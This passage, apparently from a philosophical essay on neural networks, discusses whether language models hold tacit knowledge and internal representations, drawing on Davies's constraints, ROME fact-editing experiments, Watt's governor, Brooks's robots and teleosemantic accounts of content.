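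The map is of limited use for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" if it does not. They tested four models with published weights. When the list of words was at the start of the model's own reply, immediately before the next word, the models reliably chose a neighbour. When the same list was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the reply, the models often failed, even though the map was at least as clear in their activations as in the first case.

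In a second test, the list was followed by pairs of words that fit an unstated rule, for example that the second word lies two steps below the first. The models had to complete a new pair. They scored only about 40 per cent, even on the small grid. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not too difficult for them. Lepori and colleagues also found that the grid was less distinct in the activations for the example pairs, where the models needed it, than in those for the list.

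Leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models solved the same problems almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so we don't know whether they formed a map and failed to use it or never formed a complete one. Later models may well do better. In the models they could examine, however, Lepori and colleagues found that a structure can be present in the activations and still contribute little to a task that requires it. This resembles the version of CHESS that executes a rule about its queen but cannot apply the rule to anything else.

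### Order that grows on a grid

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* describes a system small enough for researchers to inspect every cell. It is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, except that its rule is learned through training. All cells share this rule, which has 18,658 parameters. The task is to determine whether a string such as "id + id × id" is a legal arithmetic expression, where "id" stands for any number or variable. The grid has one row and one column for each symbol in the string, and all its cells start at zero. At every step, each cell updates using its neighbours' values and the symbols for its row and column. Training corrects only the value in the corner cell that links the first symbol to the last.

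The paper compares the trained grid with the similar chart produced by CKY, a standard parsing algorithm. Each chart entry lists the grammatical categories that could cover the stretch from one symbol to another. On "id + id × id", the correlation between the trained grid and the chart was 0.71, against about −0.09 for untrained grids, even though training did not use the chart. For three other grammars, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.25, so the resemblance is loose. The grid stayed almost flat when the task required no nested structure, such as checking that a string consists entirely of the letter "a".

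The order on the grid also affects the answers. Freezing the half of the grid that corresponds to the chart reduced accuracy from 100 to 85 per cent, while freezing the other half did not reduce it. Shuffling the cells at every step reduced accuracy to 54 per cent, close to guessing. The weights hold a local rule, the chart-like pattern exists only while the automaton runs, and the grammar is not a distinct item anywhere in this system.

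The paper reports that the pattern grows back after researchers reset every cell to zero. This reset only restarts the run, because zero is the starting state and the symbols remain available at every step. Recovery from random noise is more informative because it shows that the automaton reaches the right answer from many different states, much as a Hopfield network does.

The paper also reports perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, after training on strings of 12 or fewer, and concludes that this exceeds what any finite-state machine could do. However, the long legal strings were flat, and a very simple machine can check a flat expression by confirming that operators and "id" alternate. The same model failed on brackets nested two or more deep. A version trained on more nested examples, two to four levels deep, could handle ten levels when the string was purely nested brackets.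 This is much better evidence of something like syntax than the accuracy on long flat strings.

The paper's definitions divide the issue differently from those of Krakauer and colleagues. Its conditions for emergence concern only the process. The cells must share one update rule, interact locally, and update together without outside coordination. Internal organisation that matches the grammar is a condition only for calling the result syntactic processing. On this approach, a pattern can be emergent whatever the system represents, and the need for internal structure depends on which ability someone wants to attribute to the system. The conditions for emergence are too strict for a general definition that covers trained networks, since they exclude any transformer whose attention connects distant words directly. But the separation between emergence and internal structure does not depend on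 them, and someone could keep it while adopting a broader account of emergence, such as coarse-graining.

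## Tacit knowledge: between a stored rule and mere conformity

An expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule when it looks up a statement of that rule in its database. Almost no trained network meets this standard, because networks spread what they learn over shared weights. A weaker standard requires only that the network's behaviour conform to the rule, but too many rules then qualify. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour conforms equally well to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to one about slitted and round pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could distinguish the two rules, but it would not show what inside the network produces the answers.

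In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected to the linguist Noam Chomsky's explanation of speech by rules that speakers follow but cannot state. If several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and none is written down in the speaker's head, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. Gareth Evans, and later Martin Davies, answered that the causes of the speaker's behaviour can have the same structure as one set of rules and not another.

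### A hundred sentences

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) sets out Evans's example of an imagined language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald. A theorist can list the meanings of all hundred sentences or derive them from 21 principles, one for each word and one for combining words. The combining principle makes a sentence true if its predicate fits the thing named. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

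Suppose two speakers respond to the same hundred sentences in the same way. The list speaker has a hundred separate internal states, one for each sentence. The word speaker has twenty, one for each word, so understanding a sentence involves two states and each state helps with ten sentences. The speakers also differ in how they learn, forget and change.

| What happens | List speaker | Word speaker |
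|---|---|---|
| Learning the language | Has to learn all 100 sentences | Can manage with 19 |
| Losing one state | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| "a" comes to name Paul | Has to change ten states | Has to change one |

The 19 sentences could be the ten that contain "a" and the nine others that contain "F". Every word appears in them alongside a familiar one, so the word speaker can work out the other 81 sentences.

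Wright noticed that Evans's theory has 21 principles but only 20 states, which leaves the principle for combining words without a role. Davies used patterns of revision to give it one. Suppose speakers start using the same sentences as denials, so that "Fa" now means that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate state for combining words could adapt with one change, while a speaker whose ten predicate states each included instructions for combining would need ten.

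*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a case, also from Davies, in which the pattern of loss is misleading. A speaker has memorised the list, but stores its entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If a supply failure wipes out a whole row, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once, as the word speaker would, but only because the entries are stored next to each other, not because of their content. Revision should expose the difference, since this speaker would still have to make ten changes on learning that "a" now names Paul. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this solves the problem, because some other accident might produce the right pattern of revision too. That is true of any single test, but an accident that reproduced the word speaker's learning, forgetting and revision together would be hard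 to distinguish from having a state for each word.

### Davies's three constraints

In a 1990 paper on neural networks, Davies turned this idea into three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs can be described as meaning something.
2. Causal systematicity: where several steps from input to output follow a common pattern in meaning, they also have a common cause inside the system. Davies looks for a "component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
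3. Syntactic structure: inputs that share the relevant meaning also share a physical property, which brings that mechanism into play. "Syntactic" here refers to physical form and has nothing to do with grammar.

A pocket calculator that adds column by column, using the same circuit for every carry, can meet all three. Its inputs stand for numbers, and in both 27 + 15 and 48 + 36 the signals for the last digits of the two numbers trigger the carrying circuit. No part of the calculator contains a statement of the rule for carrying, but on Davies's account the calculator tacitly knows it. A machine that looked up every sum in a table would give the same answers without knowing the rule, and damage to one entry would affect only one sum.

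Of the three versions of Cummins's program CHESS, only the one with an instruction to deploy its queen early tacitly knows a rule about queens, because that instruction is a common cause of all its early queen moves. In the version with misjudged scoring, the early queen moves also have a common cause, but the same search and scoring produce every other move. On Budding's account, a common factor should not affect unrelated cases, so this version doesn't tacitly know the rule. Nor does the version that brings its queen out because of strong opponents, since part of the cause is outside the program. The habit is emergent only in these last two versions, so finding tacit knowledge of a rule is different from finding that a pattern has emerged.

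### Distributed networks and transformers

Davies denied that more complex networks, with distributed representations, can have tacit knowledge, because they fail the syntactic constraint. His argument relies on what Paul Smolensky called the dimension shift. In a symbolic program the symbol for coffee is the same everywhere, but a distributed network may use slightly different patterns of activation for coffee in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes them, and the network also lacks causal systematicity.

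Schröder (1998) objected in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought* that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. This seems wrong, since a network may handle new inputs well and a table cannot handle them at all. Schröder proposed changing the definition of causal systematicity.

Budding keeps that definition and relaxes the syntactic constraint instead. Inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as the network gives them vectors that lie close together. According to Budding, transformers do this because their embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, places similar words near one another. Because their vectors are close, similar inputs tend to undergo the same processing.

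Budding may concede too much to Davies about single words. In the GPT models that provide Budding's main evidence, a token's starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token and another for its position. "Coffee" therefore contributes the same vector wherever it occurs, and context changes it only in later layers. Phrases with the same meaning but few words in common, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars", are the harder cases because the starting vectors alone cannot link them.

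Closeness between vectors is also a weaker condition than the one Davies wanted. Paris and Rome are both European capitals, so their vectors are probably close, yet a model has to treat them differently when someone asks where the Colosseum is. Nearby vectors make a shared mechanism more likely, but only interventions can show that there is one. Budding therefore bases much of the case on an intervention experiment.

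### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally continues with "Seattle". The researchers then added random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. If P is the probability of the correct answer, the effect of that state is

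P(with noise, one state restored) − P(with noise).

This method is called causal tracing. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP blocks. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

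They tested this by changing the weights, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the key k is the MLP's internal activity at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower". The value v is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix is

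Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C summarises how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the tower's key now produces the new value. For another key k′, the output changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, if k is (1, 0) and k′ is (0, 1), this product is 0 and the other memory does not change. Real keys overlap more than this, so an edit can disturb other facts slightly.

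In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues report that the edits also carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect other subjects. Budding describes an edit that changed the tower's location to Berlin, after which the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding thinks this is how a causal common factor should behave. If a network had memorised each phrasing separately, changing one answer would not change the others. The edits did not generalise perfectly and sometimes affected unrelated facts, so Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

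However, the edit is weaker evidence that the old fact had a common cause than that the new one does, because every prompt containing "Eiffel Tower" passes through the state that ROME changes. A strong enough signal for Rome at that point could override the old answer in many phrasings, even if the network had previously produced "Paris" by a different route for each one. The case for the old fact would be stronger if removing something from the unedited network made it lose "Paris" in every phrasing but keep its other facts.

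### What an edit changes, and where

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested edited models with harder questions. In its examples, ROME changed a model's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, and for whom to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The edits scored much lower on symmetry, which requires the new fact to hold when reversed, and on synonymy, which requires it to hold when a word is replaced with a synonym. The paper concludes that ROME alters only the association between the exact tokens, and that such associations look more like "brittle patterns of token expression" than factual knowledge.

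Failures of symmetry damage Budding's case less than failures of synonymy do. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction, so the reversed statement needs a second edit. A model might still have a common mechanism for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. It would then tacitly know something narrower than the fact, closer to "if the subject is the Eiffel Tower and the question is about its location, answer Rome". But a mechanism that stops working when a synonym appears does not cover even the pattern Budding describes.

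Other critics question whether the experiment found the right place. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing elsewhere in the network worked about as well as editing at the location causal tracing identified. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows where researchers can write a fact, which may not be where the network had stored it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated causal tracing in a toy transformer with two layers, and the first MLP again scored higher than the second. This supports the claim that earlier MLPs matter for recall, but it relies on the method that Hase and colleagues had questioned.

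In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for everything connected with a fact by editing it. They changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Because earlier studies had found facts spread over several layers, they used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that alters more than one layer. They used a second network, trained to break down the MLPs' computation into features, to graph the features behind the model's answer before and after the edit.

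Across 500 edits of different facts, features that had been inactive before the edit made up 94 per cent of the graph after it. Most of this was background noise. When the researchers kept only changes larger than almost all of those on control prompts about other subjects, the share of newly strengthened features fell to 14 per cent. Some of the features they picked out concerned the history and geography surrounding the old and new answers.

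Changing a single feature rarely affected the answer. In tests on 24 edits, changing the top 5 per cent of the selected features together raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen for their overall influence. The selected features had no clear advantage in suppressing the old answer. The feature network was trained on the unedited model and described the edited model less faithfully, so some apparent changes may be errors in the description.

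If facts are spread out in this way, it is a mistake to look for the Eiffel Tower's location in one layer, but the network may still have tacit knowledge of it. A group of features in several layers could be the common factor, provided the same group operates across different phrasings. Friedman and Song's experiment does not show whether it does, because they released a tool that pools results from several phrasings but did not evaluate it. Wright had suggested in 1986, using the example of homing pigeons, that a system might embody many pieces of information without having a separate physical state for each. His suggestion may fit language models better than Evans's twenty states.

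### Representation without a represented rule

Tacit knowledge is an alternative to representing a rule, but it still involves representation, because Davies's first constraint requires meaningful inputs and outputs. The mechanism between them needs no meaning of its own, and Budding follows Davies on this point. This fits Cummins's distinction between representing a rule and executing it, and Davies's account adds a way to tell whether a single mechanism executes the rule in every case.

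In the editing experiment, the matrix Ŵ turns the tower's key into a new value, but no part of the matrix has to explicitly represent the fact that the tower is in Rome. The value is a temporary activation that later layers use to produce the answer, so it is a much better candidate for a representation than the matrix. A network could therefore have tacit knowledge of a fact in its weights and form a representation of the answer whenever a prompt requires it.

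Krakauer and colleagues worry that a network might only have memorised its answers. Causal systematicity also answers this worry, because separately stored cases have no common mechanism. It would be a better condition than representation for ruling out memorisation.

Wright objected that causal structure is not enough to justify talk of meaning. A theorist could keep the list of a hundred sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a". This would explain the patterns of learning and loss without saying that the speaker knows what "a" means. The objection is fair, but the theorist would also have to explain why damage to that state affects judgements about John but not Harry. The simplest explanation is that the state links "a" to John, and this explanation relies on what "a" means.

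*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses Smolensky's view that a theory of rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but that the network does not know the rules even tacitly. This view and the tacit-knowledge account predict different results from interventions. If a rule is only an idealised description, there should be no mechanism whose removal disables every use of the rule and nothing else.

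### Whether it is knowledge

Evans thought tacit knowledge was very different from belief. A rat that once fell ill from a food may avoid it, and people may casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief could use it to protect a child or murder a rival, while the rat only avoids the food. A belief can serve any number of purposes, but the word speaker's state for "a" serves only to understand and produce sentences with "a". Evans called such states "inferentially insulated" from the rest of a person's thoughts. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes from this that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge".

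Philosophers disagree about whether people's knowledge of their own language is like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes it as largely inaccessible to consciousness. Waights Hickman argues in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* that speakers have rational access to facts and principles about meaning, and calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. If Waights Hickman is right, human speakers are a poor model for a network whose rules are cut off from the rest of its processing.

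Budding sets the dispute aside and uses "tacit knowledge" because the term helps explain behaviour. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes the term to settle whether a model knows things in the ordinary sense. Davies's constraints do not settle that question, because the calculator meets them even though its carrying circuit can be used only for sums.

Facts in a language model may be less insulated than the rule in the calculator. The model that mentioned the Brandenburg Gate used the tower's new location to describe a walk, which goes beyond repeating an answer. But a model that cannot state the edited fact in reverse, or fails to apply it when the prompt uses a synonym, falls far short of a person who learns that a monument has moved. To justify calling this knowledge, researchers would have to show that an edited model also uses the new location for purposes unlike those of the edit,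 such as working out a train fare to the tower or correcting a guidebook.

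## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

The editing experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that a temporary activation is a better candidate for a representation than the weights that produce it. Judging this requires a standard for what counts as a representation, and machine-learning researchers often use a very weak one. Ramsey complained in 2017 that they call almost any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees and quotes Ramsey's remark that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". By that standard, every working network contains many representations, so the internal-representation requirement would exclude very little.

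Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* had proposed a stricter test, the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it does the job of representing in that particular system. Treating the state as a stand-in for something must explain more than treating it as a cause. A gun's firing pin fails this test. It responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, and saying that it represents the trigger's movement adds nothing to that explanation. A road map passes because a driver can use it in place of the streets to plan a route before leaving home. If the map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the driver will get stuck at the river, and we can't explain why it happened there without mentioning what the map stands for.

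### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This loose sense is common in machine learning, where it lets researchers compare the layers of a network without first debating what the word means.

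However, Level 1 cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach to the left for a cup on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but its states carry as much information about the cup as before. Level 1 also cannot explain what a network gains by processing its input. Processing can preserve or lose information but cannot add any, so by the Level 1 standard no layer could represent more about a photograph than the raw pixels do.

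Level 2 requires information that is relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify a face, but that information is easy to extract only after later stages of the visual system have processed it. Researchers usually test for a usable format with a linear probe, assuming that the next stage of the system can do at least as much as the probe can. Level 2 also allows for mistakes. If a brain area's task is to detect faces, it makes a mistake when it responds to an electric socket that looks like a face. But researchers have to decide what the task is and what the rest of the system can read, and a state that is easy to read may still have no effect on anything.

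At Level 3, a representation is a state that the system uses. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many parts of its nervous system carry information about the direction. Neuroscientists single out one visual area, MT, because interfering with it changes the monkey's decision. But this kind of evidence may not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey, but they still debate what its activity represents.

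Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. But the internal-representation requirement concerns what produces a network's success, so only Level 3 is adequate for it. A state's influence on behaviour must be connected to the information in the right way. The firing pin shows that influence alone is not enough.

Yetman tries to specify this connection. On Yetman's account, a system has a representation R of some feature z if it meets four conditions:

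1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: the system can use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to z.
4. Role: R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. The measure of information is mutual information:

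I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half the sentences in a collection have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so the subject's grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit. If an internal state matches that number nine times out of ten for both singular and plural subjects, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject. The subject carries the same amount of information about the state, because mutual information is symmetrical. The other three conditions are meant to explain why the state represents the subject and not the other way round.

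Information is exploitable only if it can guide behaviour in a way that fits its content. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink in the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it to do anything involving ink.

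Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. A squirrel, for example, reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. Its goal and sense of the layout provide a single explanation for all its routes, whereas a purely physical explanation would differ for each route. Some philosophers require representations to explain success, but Yetman thinks this is too strict. A person who always holds a map upside down will get lost as reliably as a competent user of the same map will arrive.

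### The steam governor

Philosophers have long tested such conditions on James Watt's governor, a device from the late eighteenth century that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine drives machinery through a flywheel, which should turn at a constant speed even when the boiler pressure varies or workers connect another machine. The governor has a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel, and two arms hinged to the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

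In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that minds may be more like this governor than like computers. His equation for the angle of the arms is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The strength of gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term describes the outward push from the rotation, the second the pull of gravity, and the third the friction that stops the arms from swinging for ever. When the arms have settled at an angle, their acceleration and velocity are zero, which leaves

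cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. This calculation treats the engine's speed as fixed. In a working engine, the angle sets the valve and the valve affects the speed, so the angle and the speed continually affect each other.

Van Gelder compares Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which Wheeler (1993) describes step by step in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*. The computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to adjust the valve, adjusts it and starts again. Its parts pass representations of speed and pressure to one another. Watt's governor does the same job without separate stages of measuring, calculating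 and acting, and van Gelder concludes that it represents nothing.

Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. His main argument is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which is a more subtle relationship than one standing in for the other. He also argues that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, and that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Even that correlation breaks down whenever the speed changes, because the arms take time to catch up.

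Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, defends the objection. He argues that a representation needs a user, another part of the system that acts on it because of the information it carries. Here the user is the valve. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into a position, which can move the valve through a linkage. Engineers don't say that the arms stand in for the speed, because this is obvious in such a simple machine. The arms are sometimes slightly wrong because they lag behind the speed, but a representation can be wrong.

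Bechtel is right that lag doesn't stop the governor's arms from representing the engine's speed. Arms that are a moment behind still carry a lot of information about the speed, as a slow speedometer does. The speedometer example also undermines van Gelder's main argument, because a speedometer represents a car's speed even when the driver uses it to adjust that speed.

Most of the standards so far give Bechtel's answer:

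| Standard | Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed? |
|---|---|
| Level 1, information | Yes, because the angle depends on the speed |
| Level 2, usability | Yes, because a simple linkage can turn the angle into a valve setting |
| Level 3, use | Yes, because someone who lifts the arms by hand will close the valve, as if the engine were running fast |
| Yetman's four conditions | Apparently yes, because the governor also works under many loads and pressures |
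| Ramsey's test | Doubtful, because the arms may be just another link in a chain of causes |

If the four conditions are sufficient, one of the best-known feedback loops contains a representation. This is awkward for Yetman, who introduces representations by contrasting them with feedback loops and cites van Gelder's paper for the loops. The firing pin may also qualify, since it carries information about the trigger and makes the gun fire when someone pulls the trigger, in all kinds of weather.

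Bechtel accepts that the governor has a representation, though a very low-level one. Van Gelder's own position makes this hard to reject. Eliasmith (1997) points out in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that van Gelder later allows systems of this type to contain representations, which might be trajectories or attractors. An attractor is a state towards which a system settles, like a memory in a Hopfield network. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not be representational if so many things can be representations. But we should not expect calling the arm angle a representation to explain much, because someone who understands the equation and the linkage already knows how the governor will behave.

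### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar case in the 1980s by building robots. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks instead built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer steered it away from anything nearby, a second made it wander in random directions, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer maintained a map for the others to use. Brooks thought a robot could use the world itself as its model, because it could always check its surroundings with its sensors.

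Another of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One set of behaviours found a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of it. They sent no message to the arm. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. In Cummins's terms, Herbert had inexplicit information that a can was within reach, because its programmers had arranged for it to stop in front of cans. If it stopped for some other reason, the arm would reach even if no can was there.

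Yetman's conditions might even count the stillness of the wheels as a representation of a can, since the arm relies on it and the arrangement works in many offices. Brooks's robots are therefore poor evidence that behaviour needs no representations of any kind. They do show that a machine can find its way around a cluttered building without a detailed internal model, which many researchers had thought necessary.

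The usual reply is that Allen and Herbert deal only with things their sensors can detect. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called some tasks "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent, do not exist or are highly abstract. Planning next year's holiday is one such task, because sensors cannot detect future events. Baker and colleagues mention place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular location. These cells can also become active in an order that matches a route the animal has never taken through a maze. Feedback from the route cannot explain this, because the animal is not on it. The governor cannot do anything similar, because its arms respond only to the engine's current speed.

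Language models are harder to classify. Almost everything they write about is absent, but the words for it are in the input, and a model might need to respond only to those words. Abstract properties give a better reason to expect an internal stand-in. To choose between "is" and "are", a model has to respond to the grammatical number of the subject, even though singular subjects share no letter or sound. This isn't proof that some internal state stands in for grammatical number, because a huge table of sentences would also produce the right verb for every sentence it contained.

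### What a representation is about

Even if the governor's arms represent something, these conditions do not determine what they represent. Their angle carries information about the speed of the engine, the speed of the spindle and the force on the balls. A common way to narrow this down is to look for a structural correspondence, which is a way of matching internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of navigation, rats use this pattern to find the shortest route.

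Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that structural correspondences are too common to be enough for representation. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. First, later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to that, so their colours represent nothing. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match the outside ones. This rules out the asteroids, because they don't affect whether the frog catches a fly.

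It is hard to tell whether a language model's internal state represents the world or only text about the world. Abdou and colleagues found that the activations for colour words in several models partly match the similarities between the colours themselves. But people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model could learn the same pattern from word statistics and use only those statistics.

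A model's task determines which correspondence matters for its success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state the facts, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in identifying a system's task from the outcomes that reinforced its behaviour. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, reinforces probable text whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings favours some answers partly because the raters think they are true.

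A model with only the first kind of training might still represent the world as a means of predicting text, just as someone who knows the real capital can imitate someone who doesn't. To test this, Williams proposes shifting a model's activations towards either the true pattern of countries and capitals or the pattern of words that occur together, and seeing which change improves its predictions more. The two patterns should differ, because people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Chen and colleagues showed that pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates makes a model worse at naming its country, but they did not test the pattern of words that occur together.

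Other philosophers rely on selection more directly. According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets this function from a process of selection, such as evolution, learning or design. Ruth Millikan, who helped develop the theory, argues that a state can represent something even if it has never done so accurately. If engineers build a detector for radiation leaks and it gives only false alarms, each alarm still represents a leak.

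*Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this theory to language models and reaches a sceptical conclusion. Pre-training selects for accurate predictions of text, so the model's activations represent which words tend to occur together. Further training changes what the activations represent, but only to what people believe. The paper adds that a system can understand something without representations directed at the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that language models get their connection to the world from human raters and have none of their own.

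The difference between beliefs and facts matters when the raters are wrong. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reinforce "Sydney". But in most cases raters prefer the true answer because it is true, so the facts also help to explain why training reinforced it. Natural selection works through intermediate steps too, since a fly contributes to a frog's offspring only through the frog's digestion. Supporters of the sceptical conclusion need a reason to stop at the raters' beliefs instead of tracing the causes back to the facts. Their argument is also weaker for models trained on tasks with automatic checks, because whether a computer program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

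A drawback of basing content on history is that identical networks can differ in what they represent. In principle, two large networks could have the same weights although only one had been trained, much as two different patterns gave the four-unit memory network the same weights. They would respond identically to every input, but on a selection account only the trained one would represent anything. The internal-representation requirement would then imply that one shows emergence and the other does not. Williams's account has the same consequence, because it takes a model's task from its training.

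### A formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, avoid the dispute about meaning by defining a world model in terms of functions. One of their examples is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of the living room, w, into an image, α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into commands for the motors. The activations contain a world model if, for every state of the room,

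g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ reduces the whole room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and g reads a position from the network's activations. The equation requires the two positions to match. Both functions must be simple. Many experiments use a linear probe for g, because a sufficiently complicated g could work out the position by itself and would show little about the network. The definition resembles coarse-graining, since φ merges all room states in which the robot is in the same place.

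Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. For instance, tables of word co-occurrence already contain rough information about some geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not prove that the model learned it. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to rate how positive a review is must contain that information somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising.

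Neither condition guarantees that the network uses its world model. For that, Li and colleagues require a function φ₂ such that, for any activations z,

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

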